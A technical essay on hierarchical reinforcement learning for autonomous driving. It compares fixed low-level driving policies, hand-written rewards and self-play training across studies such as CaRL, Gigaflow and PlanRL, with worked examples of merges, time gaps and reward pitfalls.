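*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013) compares two ways of using ready-made policies. If the designer adds the policies to the basic actions, the best overall policy is still available, but planning can take longer when the initial value estimates are too optimistic. If the designer replaces the basic actions with them, planning is usually faster but may miss the best overall policy. In a car, keeping the basic actions means the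 agent controls the pedals and steering wheel directly, so it must again learn safety from the reward.

Letting the agent interrupt a policy recovers part of the loss without adding any actions. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open area using seven controllers, each heading straight for a different landmark. If the agent must reach each landmark before choosing again, the trip takes 600 steps. If it can switch early, it cuts the corners and takes 474. The best route with free movement takes 425, so interruption recovers 72% of the loss. A truck loses time in the same way if it must settle in the middle lane before moving on to the next.

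### Three meanings of "best"

Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes three standards for a policy:

- An *optimal* policy has the highest return of all policies.
- A *hierarchically optimal* policy has the highest return of those the hierarchy allows.
- A *recursively optimal* policy does each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own measure, given the policies below it.

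When the low-level policies are fixed, Q-learning over options converges to a hierarchically optimal policy under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. Dietterich's MAXQ also learns the subtasks and guarantees only recursive optimality.

In a small maze, for example, a robot in the left-hand room has to reach a goal in the right-hand room and loses 1 point per move. The subtask "leave the room" rewards both doors equally, so the robot learns to take the nearer one. But the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the robot starts 3 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one, it takes the lower door and loses 9 points instead of 6.

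A lane-change policy trained only to reach the next lane quickly can make the same mistake, for example by finishing close behind a slow truck. The programmer can correct this by giving each end state of the subtask its true value, which in the maze is −2 for one door and −6 for the other. On a road, the programmer would have to know the value of every position in traffic, which is what the high-level agent is supposed to learn.

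### A merge that the time gap rules out

Suppose a car has to leave a lane that ends in 40 metres. In the next lane, 4-metre cars are driving at 4 m/s with 2-metre gaps. The car's fixed lane-change policy moves over only if there will be a time gap of at least 1 second both ahead and behind. At this speed, it needs a 12-metre gap: 4 metres in front, 4 metres behind and 4 metres for the car itself. The agent can request a lane change repeatedly, but the policy won't carry it out until such a gap appears.

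Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) simulated traffic like this in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated drivers may slow down to let another car in, but only once it reaches into their lane or comes within a few centimetres of it, so a car that waits in its own lane gets no help. If it edges over and the driver behind slows by 1 m/s, the 2-metre gap grows to 5 metres in three seconds, which is just enough for the car to fit.

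When Saxena and colleagues let the IDM and MOBIL drive the ego vehicle, the vehicle rarely started a lane change. Their learned agent, which controls the rates at which acceleration and steering change, repeatedly probed the next lane until it found room, and it outperformed two planners based on model predictive control. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) also observes that overly conservative methods sometimes fail to create a gap.

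Suppose the reward per second is the car's speed divided by 5 m/s, and γ is 0.99. Driving in the other lane indefinitely at 4 m/s is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80. If the car has stopped at the end of its lane and the traffic takes a minute to clear, waiting is worth 80 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 44. Edging in over five seconds is worth about 76, or 75 if it carries a 1% risk of a crash with a 10-point penalty. The fixed time gap therefore reduces the agent's return by about 31 points.

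Edging in may not be better driving. The calculation uses a crash penalty of 10 points, which is far too lenient by the standards of Knox and colleagues, and it leaves out the effect on drivers who have to brake. A designer may deliberately rule out the manoeuvre. A designer who wants to allow it may only need to add one more policy, such as the "push" choice of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which puts the car on the line between two lanes.

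Direct control also needs a hand-written specification. Saxena and colleagues wrote a reward with seven terms, covering speed, sideways position, heading, two kinds of jerkiness, being in the target lane and the distance to the end of the lane.

### The choices that leave the reward

| What somebody has to set | If it is too permissive | If it is too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap, such as the 1, 2 or 3 seconds in the truck of Pathare and colleagues | The car cannot stop when the one ahead brakes hard | The car misses merges and loses time |
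| Braking limit, such as MOBIL's 4 m/s² for the new follower | The car forces others to brake hard | It finds few gaps it may enter |
| Lane-change threshold, such as MOBIL's 0.1 m/s² | The car changes lanes for trivial gains | It stays behind slow traffic |
| Planner costs, such as the weights on clearance and progress | The planner squeezes past other vehicles | It waits for an empty road |
| List of manoeuvres, such as H-CtRL's nine target speeds | The agent has more dangerous choices to learn to avoid | Some situations have no good choice |

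Most of these settings are easier to inspect than a reward. An engineer, a regulator and a passenger can all interpret a time gap of 1 second in the same way and work out the following distance it implies. A penalty of 0.5 points for a short gap is harder to interpret because its effect depends on every other reward term and on the discount factor.

Planner costs are the exception because they are also weighted sums. Knox and colleagues point out that a planner's cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so their sanity checks apply to both. They also repeat a textbook rule that a reward should measure outcomes, not prescribe how to achieve them. Knowledge about how to drive belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, where learning can correct it. A fixed policy also keeps this knowledge out of the reward, but learning cannot correct it.

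A fixed low-level policy is also easier to test than a reward term. An engineer can run the IDM towards a stationary queue at any speed and distance before training begins. With a reward term, the engineer can compare the returns of imagined trips, as Knox and colleagues do, but has to train an agent to see how it will drive. Testing each policy separately does not cover the whole system, however, because an agent can combine two sound policies badly.

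An engineer can change a setting without retraining the agent, but this can cause problems. Suppose the time gap is raised from 1 second to 2 after training. The agent has learned that a 30-metre gap in the next lane is worth entering at 20 m/s, because the car needs only 20 metres and can keep its speed. With the new setting, the car needs 40 metres, so it brakes as soon as it enters the gap. The car follows more cautiously at once, but the agent's estimates are out of date. Changing an ordinary reward, by contrast, has no effect until the agent trains again.

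A wrong value in a fixed policy also tends to have a more predictable effect than a wrong value in a reward. If the time gap is 10% too short, the car follows roughly 10% too closely. A small error in a reward can make a completely different policy optimal, and the learning algorithm searches for that policy. Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from, as Pathare and colleagues found when their operating-cost reward produced a truck that drove very slowly. But a planner also searches for the lowest cost, so an error in its weights can have equally surprising effects.

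### A planner's cost as the agent's reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving*, use the same cost function at both levels. Their agent chooses about once a second between speeding up, slowing down, changing to the left or right lane, and keeping its lane and speed. A motion planner then generates a set of trajectories that all converge on the middle of the target lane, and it picks the one with the lowest total cost. That cost is a weighted sum of three terms:

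- the difference between the planned speed and the reference speed set by the chosen behaviour, with later moments counting more;
- 1 / (1 + the sum of the planned speeds), which is lower for trajectories that cover more ground;
- a term for the distance to obstacles.

For each decision, the agent's reward is the negative of the driven trajectory's cost, multiplied by a scaling factor. At the end of a trip, the agent receives 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision or running out of time, −10 for running a red light or −1 for being in the wrong lane. Nobody has to write separate rewards for speed and clearance at each step, but the planner's weights now determine both what the agent learns and which trajectory the car takes.

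A cost that works for choosing a trajectory may be a poor reward. If the planner adds up ten speeds, the second term is 1 for a stationary car, about 0.02 at 5 m/s and about 0.01 at 10 m/s. Starting to move therefore lowers the cost about a hundred times as much as going from 5 to 10 m/s. "Keep" uses the car's current speed as the reference, so driving slowly doesn't increase the first term either. The main incentive to go faster is the discounted reward for reaching the goal. The obstacle term as printed also increases with distance, so without a negative weight it would encourage both the planner and the agent to pass close to obstacles.

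Wang and colleagues argue that splitting the task in this way does not lose the optimal solution. Their derivation discounts once per decision instead of once per time step, which matters little if decisions are short and similar in length. A bigger problem is that the planner minimises the cost of the current behaviour without accounting for where the car will be when the next behaviour starts. It may choose a low-cost trajectory that ends too close to a truck for an easy lane change. In Dietterich's terms, the result is recursively optimal at best. The planner also treats the obstacles on its map as stationary, and the agent has to learn from the resulting failures.

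On trips among moving traffic in CARLA, the system reached the goal in 95% of 40 attempts in one town and 88% in another, compared with 85% and 82% for the best of the eight other methods. The comparison is loose because the other methods had trained in the first town, while this system had trained in a third town with more multi-lane roads. A version trained only on the end-of-trip rewards failed more often, so the planner's costs helped the agent learn. An agent that controlled the car directly barely improved in training.

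The costs alone were not enough. When the agent started from random weights, it mostly followed its route and did not change lanes. The successful agent had first learned from human decisions in SUMO, so part of the specification came from demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained agent in a real car on a 700-metre campus road, at no more than 15 km/h. They adjusted some of the planner's parameters but did not retrain the agent. The car overtook a cyclist several times, and nobody had to intervene. The test was small, but it shows that a designer can sometimes adapt the low level to a new vehicle and keep the high-level agent unchanged.

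### Rewards for learned low-level policies

When the low-level policies are neural networks, designers usually have to write the missing reward terms for training those networks instead. Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta (2021), in *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving*, train five agents to drive straight, turn left, turn right, change lanes to the left and change lanes to the right. An ordinary program decides which one drives. Hu (2025), in *CoMoCAVs*, trains one network to reach and keep the left lane and another to do the same for the right lane, then trains a high-level agent to choose between them. Jin and colleagues train both levels together.

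| Design | High-level reward | Low-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gangopadhyay and colleagues | None, because a program makes the choices | For driving straight: collision, lane centring, target speed, distance to the vehicle ahead, distance to the target point, bonus for completion |
| Hu | Collision, lane change, slow vehicle close ahead, bonus for a safe lane | Collision with a vehicle or lane boundary, closeness to others, distance from the lane centre and the reference path, quick steering, bonuses for progress and speed |
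| Jin and colleagues | Average of the low-level rewards, or a fixed penalty after a violation | Violations, estimated risk, speed, size and change of steering and acceleration |

These rewards can contain the same kinds of mistake as those for direct control. Gangopadhyay and colleagues' agent for driving straight gains 1 point for each metre between it and the vehicle ahead, and loses 1 for each metre between it and its target. Let x be the car's position on a straight road, l that of the vehicle ahead and g the target. The two terms add up to

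(l − x) − (g − x) = l − g,

which does not depend on where the car is. With the printed weights, the terms cancel and encourage neither a safe distance nor progress. The agent still has its speed term and its collision penalty, and the program above it brakes when the gap becomes too small.

That program contains another set of hand-written rules, which require the car to stop at red lights, keep a minimum distance ahead and to the side, give way at junctions and start a lane change only if the target lane is clear. Gangopadhyay and colleagues translated the rules into statements that Nagini, a tool for checking Python programs, could prove in 51 seconds. This is an advantage over a reward, because nobody can prove as quickly that a trained network will stop at every red light.

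The proof shows that the program applies the rules, but not that the rules are good enough. For an ordinary lane change, the required space is the car's own length plus 2 metres in front and behind. If the car behind is 5 m/s faster, it closes a 2-metre gap in 0.4 seconds, so the program can follow this rule and still cause a crash.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues tested the system in ten situations based on common crash types and report that it handled them, but they give no collision counts. On a simple task of driving straight and turning right, the separately trained agents needed less training than a single agent or one that learned to choose between the two manoeuvres. The program already contained the correct order of the manoeuvres, so the agents had less to learn.

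Hu's high-level reward still has a distance term, even though the low-level networks are also penalized for getting too close. The term applies when a slow vehicle ahead is nearer than a chosen threshold. Hu tried four thresholds and counted the collisions of all the learning vehicles over 2,000 steps (about three minutes) for six random seeds.

| Threshold | Average collisions | Best result |
|---|---|---|
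| 2.0 | 6.67 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5.83 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 3 |

A high threshold can trigger lane changes too early, while a low one leaves too little room, because the agent must choose the same lane about ten times in a row to complete a change. The exact best value is uncertain, given six seeds and a large spread between runs, but the choice clearly matters. Even the best setting had nearly three collisions in three minutes, so penalizing closeness at both levels did not produce a low-level policy that reliably kept its distance.

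### Freezing the low level or training both

Jin and colleagues note that their high-level reward needs no separate design because it comes from the low level. For each high-level decision, the agent receives the average reward from the low-level steps that followed. If the car crashed or left the road, the agent receives the full violation penalty instead. Averaging over the ten steps in each decision would shrink a 10-point penalty to 1 point.

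The low-level reward contains all the hand-written terms. It has separate weights for violations, risk, steering and acceleration, and the risk estimate has its own settings for safe distances ahead and to the side. The speed term as printed is positive when the car deviates from its target speed, so it must be missing a minus sign. Because the high level averages the same rewards, an error like this in the code would affect both levels.

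In return, the low level can learn to carry out the behaviour that the high level chooses. This is fairly easy to judge from two of the agents that Jin and colleagues compared. Both choose a driving behaviour once a second, but one carries it out with a fixed PID controller and the other with a learned policy.

| | Fixed PID controller | Learned low level |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward per episode | 72.7 | 78.9 |
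| Mean speed | 10.43 m/s | 11.03 m/s |
| Collision rate | 0.33% | 0.09% |
| Mean distance from lane centre | 0.09 m | 0.12 m |
| Mean steering angle | 0.022 rad | 0.039 rad |

The learned low level drove faster and had fewer collisions than the fixed controller, but it steered more and kept less precisely to its lane. When both levels learned but acted equally often, the collision rate was 0.29% and the speed 9.99 m/s, so a learned low level helped little unless it could also act more often than the high level. Unlike a PID controller, the IDM brakes for the vehicle ahead, so a learned high level on top of the IDM would have been a better test of whether a fixed policy has to be less safe. The agent with the fixed controller learned fastest of all the designs.

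Dietterich's analysis helps explain why freezing the low-level policies makes learning easier. If they change, the high-level agent's earlier experience becomes misleading. Even two low-level policies that earn the same reward can leave the car in different places. Dietterich's convergence proof therefore works from the bottom up, with each level converging after the ones below it. Rezaee and colleagues, like Hu, trained their low-level policies first for much the same practical reason.

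Freezing also keeps earlier test results useful. If engineers have tested a braking policy in thousands of situations, those results still apply after the high-level agent has trained for another week. If both levels train together, every update can change how the car brakes, and engineers have to repeat the tests.

The argument for training both levels is strongest where the fixed policies lack a useful manoeuvre, as in the dense merge. A learned low-level policy could discover how to edge into a gap in traffic, which a high-level agent could never do if the policy below it keeps a fixed time gap. But someone would then have to write a low-level reward that distinguishes assertive from dangerous merging, which is the problem the fixed policies were meant to avoid.

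Designers can also alternate between the two. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that solves the subtasks, uses the result to update the value of each end state, and solves them again. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but repeating this may take as long as solving the whole problem directly. For a car, engineers would also have to test the new low-level policies in each round before freezing them again. If the aim is a simple reward and a low level that engineers can check, it is probably better to keep the fixed policies and add any missing manoeuvre by hand, at least while the list of manoeuvres stays short.

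## Simple rewards without fixed driving policies

A simple reward can also work without fixed driving policies. An agent that steers and accelerates directly might learn to drive safely from a simple reward if it gets far more simulated experience than most of the direct agents in earlier comparisons. Alternatively, a designer can keep the reward simple and have a hand-written scorer check the agent's actions while the car drives. Both approaches have produced strong results since 2025, but they usually still include rules about distance, lanes and comfort elsewhere in the design.

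### Progress multiplied by penalties

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained an agent in direct control with the reward

r = (percentage of the route covered in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ − T.

A complete route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a certain rule and drops when it doesn't.

| Rule | Factor when the car breaks it |
|---|---|
| Stay off pavements and oncoming lanes | 0 |
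| Keep to the middle of the lane | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Obey the speed limit | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Stay at least 1 second from a collision, if everyone keeps their speed | 0.5 for the next 50 seconds |
| Drive comfortably | Between 0.5 and 1 for the next 50 seconds |

Worse violations end the episode, so the agent loses the rest of the route. These violations are colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying 30 metres from the route, and standing still for 90 seconds. T deducts 1 extra point for colliding or running a red light. The reward therefore has one source of points and eleven hand-written rules.

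The reward also fails one of the checks that Knox and colleagues proposed. A car that drives half the route perfectly and then crashes gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car gets none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the crash penalty T small so that the agent doesn't learn to stand still.

The rule about time to collision matters more than it seems to. Suppose a car on a 1-kilometre route drives at 10 m/s and earns 0.1 points per step of 0.1 seconds. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Jaeger and colleagues use, the drive ahead is worth about 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points. The car can pull out in front of another vehicle now or wait 5 seconds. Waiting reduces the value to 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6. Going now with a crash probability q is worth

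10(1 − q) − q = 10 − 11q,

which is more than 6 for any risk below about 36%. But if pulling out brings the two cars within a second of a collision, the factor of 0.5 cuts the value of going to about 5, and the agent does better to wait however small the risk is. In this example, a hand-written safety margin makes the agent careful, and the crash penalty does not.

### How the older reward went wrong

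Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward as an alternative to the one used to train Roach, a 2021 driving agent. Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car's speed, position and heading match targets from a hand-written planner. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward.

Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, Roach sometimes learned to stop at a light and stay there when it turned green, because it would soon be rewarded again for standing still at red. If a light is red 80% of the time, a car that never moves again gets the full reward for speed in 80% of steps, with little risk of a crash. Many training runs eventually got past this stage, but one fully trained agent still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it.

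The planner's choice of lane caused crashes too. A route-finding algorithm determined in advance where the car should change lanes, and the episode ended if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another vehicle was in the way, the agent had to stop on the open road until that vehicle had passed, but it often failed to stop and crashed into it.

The two rewards also respond differently to increases in batch size, the number of recorded steps that PPO averages over in each update. Large batches are useful because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every violation.

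| Reward | 256 steps per batch | 1,024 steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch and the Roach reward, the agent learned not to drive on many routes, which earns the full reward for position and heading. The simple reward was clearly worse at the usual batch size, which may be why earlier researchers concluded that simple rewards don't work in traffic.

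Jaeger and colleagues then trained for 300 million steps, or 347 days of simulated driving, in a week on eight graphics processors. The score rose from 31 after 10 million steps to 64. On the same routes, Roach scored 22 and hit other vehicles almost seven times as often. A rule-based planner called PDM-Lite scored higher, at 73, with half as many vehicle collisions as CaRL, but it has an unfair advantage because it gets the type and settings of each upcoming dangerous situation from the simulator. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, at 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4.

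Jaeger and colleagues also had to write a program to create training situations, because CARLA comes with only a few. The program generates random 1-kilometre routes and tries to place a dangerous situation about every 100 metres.

### A bonus for surviving

The reward needed another change for the nuPlan benchmark. Its test drives last 15 seconds, and a car that completes its route early can earn no more reward. The agents drove aggressively to earn reward for progress and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for lasting until the end of the drive.

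With this bonus, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 among replayed vehicles and 90.6 among vehicles that follow the IDM. The best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92.8 and 92.1. CaRL outscored it, with 93.9 and 93.1, only after Jaeger and colleagues doubled the agent's training to a billion steps and replaced the factors for comfort, speeding and time to collision with a weighted sum that uses the benchmark's weights.

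The best result on nuPlan therefore came from the kind of reward that CaRL was meant to replace. Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend it in general, because agents trained with it in CARLA again learned to stand still. Standing still is harder to learn on nuPlan because the car starts at the recorded driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops.

### Training against copies

In self-play, one network drives all the cars in a simulation and learns from every car's experience. The traffic changes as the network improves. Gigaflow, a 2025 system, trained this way for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 among IDM vehicles. Jaeger and colleagues point out that Gigaflow trained for a trillion steps, a thousand times as many as their own best agent, though its simulator is so fast that the two used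 a similar amount of compute.

Gigaflow's reward has many terms, but the designer doesn't have to choose their weights before training. Each car is assigned random weights at the start of an episode, and the network receives them as an input. The network therefore learns a range of driving styles, and the designer picks one after training by fixing the weights. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani take a similar approach with safety, time and energy in their 2026 work on a truck.

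*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reward for cars that drive from camera images. Its version has eleven terms and twelve random settings, and the table shows six of the settings.

| Setting | Range in training | "Careful driver" |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
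| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for speeding | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Reward for speed along the lane | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0025 |

The careful driver has no penalty for speeding, which may not matter because the simulator caps the speed. None of the eleven reward terms measures the distance to other vehicles, so the agent has to learn its following distance from the collision penalty. According to the simplest version of the fixed-policy argument, a direct agent cannot do this.

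Even the careful setting is lenient by the standards of Knox and colleagues. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and a collision at 10 m/s costs 4. Leaving out the smaller terms and discounting, driving beats staying parked as long as

(1 − q) − 4q > 0,

so the reward favours driving until more than one 20-second trip in five ends in a crash. The trained agent can of course be much safer than this, because it earns more by avoiding crashes when it can.

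Learning to drive from images by trial and error would have taken too long, so Rowe and colleagues first trained a small network that receives exact positions and speeds instead. It drove for 25 billion steps, about 240 years of simulated driving, in 24 hours on eight processors. A larger network then drove all the cars from simple computer-drawn images. In each situation, the program copied the simulation, let the small network drive in the copy for 4 seconds and trained the larger network to plan the same path. Finally, Rowe and colleagues retrained only the part of the larger network that interprets images, using pairs of real photographs and matching drawings.

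In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, the self-play driver scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design that learned by imitating human drivers. In the most hostile traffic, the self-play driver scored 21.6 and the imitator 32.5. There the self-play driver tended to give way and get stuck, while the imitator often drove fast enough to escape. When the self-play driver crashed, its average speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitator.

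This driver used a hand-written measure of safety, progress and comfort as well as the self-play reward. It proposes 64 paths, and a learned scorer picks the one it predicts will do best on that measure. A version that plans a single path without a scorer reached 33.2. The imitator without a scorer reached only 20.7, so the self-play training still helped a lot.

### Where the rules win

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests a much simpler reward, with terms only for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Training a direct agent on this reward with PPO and self-play for 100 billion steps, or about 300 years of driving, took 20 hours on eight processors.

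Its rule-based baseline is PDM (Predictive Driver Model), the same planner as PDM-Closed. PDM cannot change lanes. It generates 15 possible trajectories by running the IDM with different target speeds, and predicts other vehicles' motion by assuming they keep their current velocity. It then scores each trajectory over 4 seconds for rule-following, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the best score.

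The test has 1,000 particularly interactive situations from recorded traffic and 1,000 random ones. A planner scores zero if it misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise, driving in the lane's direction counts for 50% of the score, keeping to the lane's centre for 30% and comfort for 20%. The table gives the results among IDM vehicles, including results for a hybrid of the two planners.

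| Situations | Planner | Reached goal | Caused a collision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | PDM | 24.8% | 1.7% | 24.0 |
| Interactive | Self-play agent | 80.2% | 4.0% | 46.7 |
| Interactive | Hybrid | 66.7% | 0.5% | 48.5 |
| Random | PDM | 67.7% | 1.2% | 63.7 |
| Random | Self-play agent | 92.2% | 1.4% | 58.8 |
| Random | Hybrid | 90.1% | 0.8% | 65.8 |

PDM scores higher than the self-play agent in random situations only because it drives more smoothly and wanders less in its lane. Its comfort score is 89 out of 100, compared with 26 for the agent. The agent reaches its goal far more often in these situations and causes about as many collisions. The simple reward doesn't cover comfort or lane-keeping, and the agent still drove roughly and wandered after 300 years of practice. In the interactive situations, PDM mostly gets stuck. The agent gets through three times as often but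 causes more than twice as many collisions.

### Overfitting to familiar drivers

The self-play agent's collision rate depends heavily on what controls the other vehicles. In the interactive situations, it caused a collision in 0.5% of tests among copies of itself, 4.0% among IDM vehicles and 21.2% among replayed vehicles. Replayed vehicles never give way, yet PDM caused collisions with them in only 3.1% of tests. The self-play agent has presumably learned to rely on its copies reacting to it.

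With more training, the agent's collision rate stayed close to zero among copies of itself but remained about ten times higher among IDM vehicles, where it did not steadily improve. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane keeping made the gap even larger. So neither extra reward terms nor more training of the same kind can replace variety in the other drivers.

Random reward weights are one way to fill the road with different driving styles. The researchers trained a separate agent in this way and fixed its reward weights to aggressive, normal and cautious settings. The aggressive driver had the most collisions, as expected, but the cautious one had slightly more than the normal one, perhaps because its hesitation in dense traffic created dangerous situations. Some drivers didn't match their settings. One normal driver failed to complete a left turn, and an aggressive one drove in the wrong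 lane. A cautious setting therefore doesn't guarantee a safe driver, and the designer still has to test the driver.

An agent that directs a fixed driving policy can also overfit to its training traffic, because it still learns which gaps other drivers will open. If it has trained only among IDM vehicles, good results among them are weak evidence that it would drive well among people.

### A scorer above the learned policy

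The hybrid planner in the table combines PDM and the self-play agent in four steps:

1. It predicts where the other vehicles will go if they keep their present velocity.
2. PDM generates its 15 trajectories and scores them.
3. If any trajectory scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
4. If all of them score zero, the program simulates the self-play agent's eight most likely actions for 1 second each, and a hand-written score picks the best.

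This reverses the roles in the design with fixed low-level policies. Fixed rules make the decisions, and the learned agent suggests actions only when no rule-based proposals are left. The agent's reward can stay short because the score includes comfort and lane keeping.

The hybrid also reverses the order of the Simplex architecture, where the simpler controller takes over near danger. The hybrid switches to the neural network when PDM finds no acceptable trajectory, which is sometimes because of danger and sometimes because PDM is stuck behind something.

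The scorer helped in nearly every kind of traffic. The hybrid caused fewer collisions than either of its parts when driving among IDM vehicles. But it still caused a collision in 14.6% of tests with replayed vehicles in the interactive situations, so the scorer caught only some of the self-play agent's mistakes.

The check looks only one second ahead, as did the planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, so an action can pass it and still make a crash unavoidable. Looking further ahead lowered the score in interactive situations. The predictions assume that other drivers never react, so over several seconds they show almost every assertive move ending in a collision.

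The hybrid's score also benefits from step 4, which ranks actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula. On nuPlan, where the simulator was too slow for these rollouts, the hybrid scored 92.5 and PDM scored 92.1. Following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve nuPlan, so there is little room for improvement. CaRL's results on nuPlan are therefore weaker evidence than its results in CARLA.

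### A planner that leaves the reward long

A low-level planner doesn't always shorten the reward. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept Roach's network and training settings but placed a trajectory planner under the agent. Ten times a second, the agent chooses an acceleration between −3.2 and 3.5 m/s² and a position up to 3.5 metres to either side of the route. The planner draws a smooth one-second path to that position, and a PID controller follows it.

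A feasibility check first limits how far the car may move sideways. It allows a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², so a car with no sideways speed can move at most

½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 metres

in one second. If the agent asks for 3.5 metres, the planner aims for 1.5. The check doesn't consider other vehicles, so it will approve a smooth, feasible path into the side of a bus.

Collision avoidance therefore has to stay in the reward, which has five terms. They cover speed, distance from the route, heading, abrupt steering and the way the episode ends. The speed term is

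1 − |v − v*| / 6,

where v* is a target speed that a hand-written rule lowers for nearby vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs. This is Roach's way of calculating the target speed, so a car that stands at a red light still gets the full point.

Lim and colleagues compared the two agents on 76 routes in CARLA, with three random seeds. They also tested both with a separate emergency-braking rule.

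| Driver | Successful trips | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 59% | 75 | 0.31 |
| PlanRL without the feasibility check | 61% | 79 | 0.34 |
| PlanRL | 67% | 80 | 0.31 |
| Roach with emergency braking | 68% | 79 | 0.14 |
| PlanRL with emergency braking | 70% | 81 | 0.14 |

The planner helped the car complete its routes but did not reduce collisions with vehicles. The braking rule more than halved these collisions for both agents. These figures suggest that PlanRL does not brake well enough without the rule, although Lim and colleagues conclude that it does. On two other sets of routes with dense traffic, PlanRL did have fewer vehicle collisions than Roach even without the rule, 0.09 compared with 0.38 per kilometre in one town and 0.58 compared with 0.94 in the other.

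CaRL successfully completed only 39% of its trips on the 76 routes. Lim and colleagues used the published network, which had been trained in a later version of CARLA and for a different benchmark, so this isn't a fair test of its reward.

Unlike the IDM, PlanRL's planner doesn't brake for the vehicle ahead, so it can't replace a distance term in the reward.

### Comparing the designs

The lane-only truck of Hoel, Wolff and Laine can stand for the design with fixed low-level policies in this comparison.

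| Design | Simulated driving | Main hand-written parts | Other traffic | What can be checked without test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-only truck | About a week | IDM, steering rule, four reward terms | Highway cars only | The IDM's response to any gap and speed |
| CaRL | About a year | Eleven rules in the reward, training situations | Better than Roach, worse than PDM-Lite | Very little |
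| Self-play with a simple reward | About 300 years | Three reward terms | Gets through, but has more collisions with unfamiliar drivers | Very little |
| Hybrid | About 300 years | PDM, scorer, three reward terms | Best overall scores, but many collisions with replayed vehicles | PDM and the scorer |
| PlanRL | About 12 days | Planner, target-speed rule, five reward terms | As many vehicle collisions as Roach on the 76 routes | The limit on sideways movement |

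The amounts of driving don't measure efficiency fairly, because staying in lane on a straight highway is much easier than crossing a city. They also matter less than they used to. If 300 years of driving can be simulated in 20 hours, needing less experience is a weak argument for fixed policies wherever a fast simulator exists. Realistic variety is harder to get, because running a simulator for longer doesn't give its drivers new habits.

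Self-play has a clear advantage in dense traffic. The self-play agent reached its goal in four fifths of the interactive situations, while PDM managed only a quarter because it cannot change lanes. A designer could narrow this difference by giving PDM a lane-change policy, but would also have to think of every other manoeuvre it lacks.

Fixed formulas such as the IDM are much easier to verify than a network that controls the car directly, because engineers can calculate their output. The main evidence that such a network is safe comes from a large number of test drives. To show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once per million kilometres, a tester needs about 3 million kilometres without a crash, in traffic similar to that on the real roads, and must repeat the test after retraining.

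A separate braking rule is an easier compromise, because engineers can check it on its own and use it with any agent. But in Lim and colleagues' tests, PlanRL completed 99% of its route on average without the rule and 93% with it, because the car braked too readily and got stuck more often.
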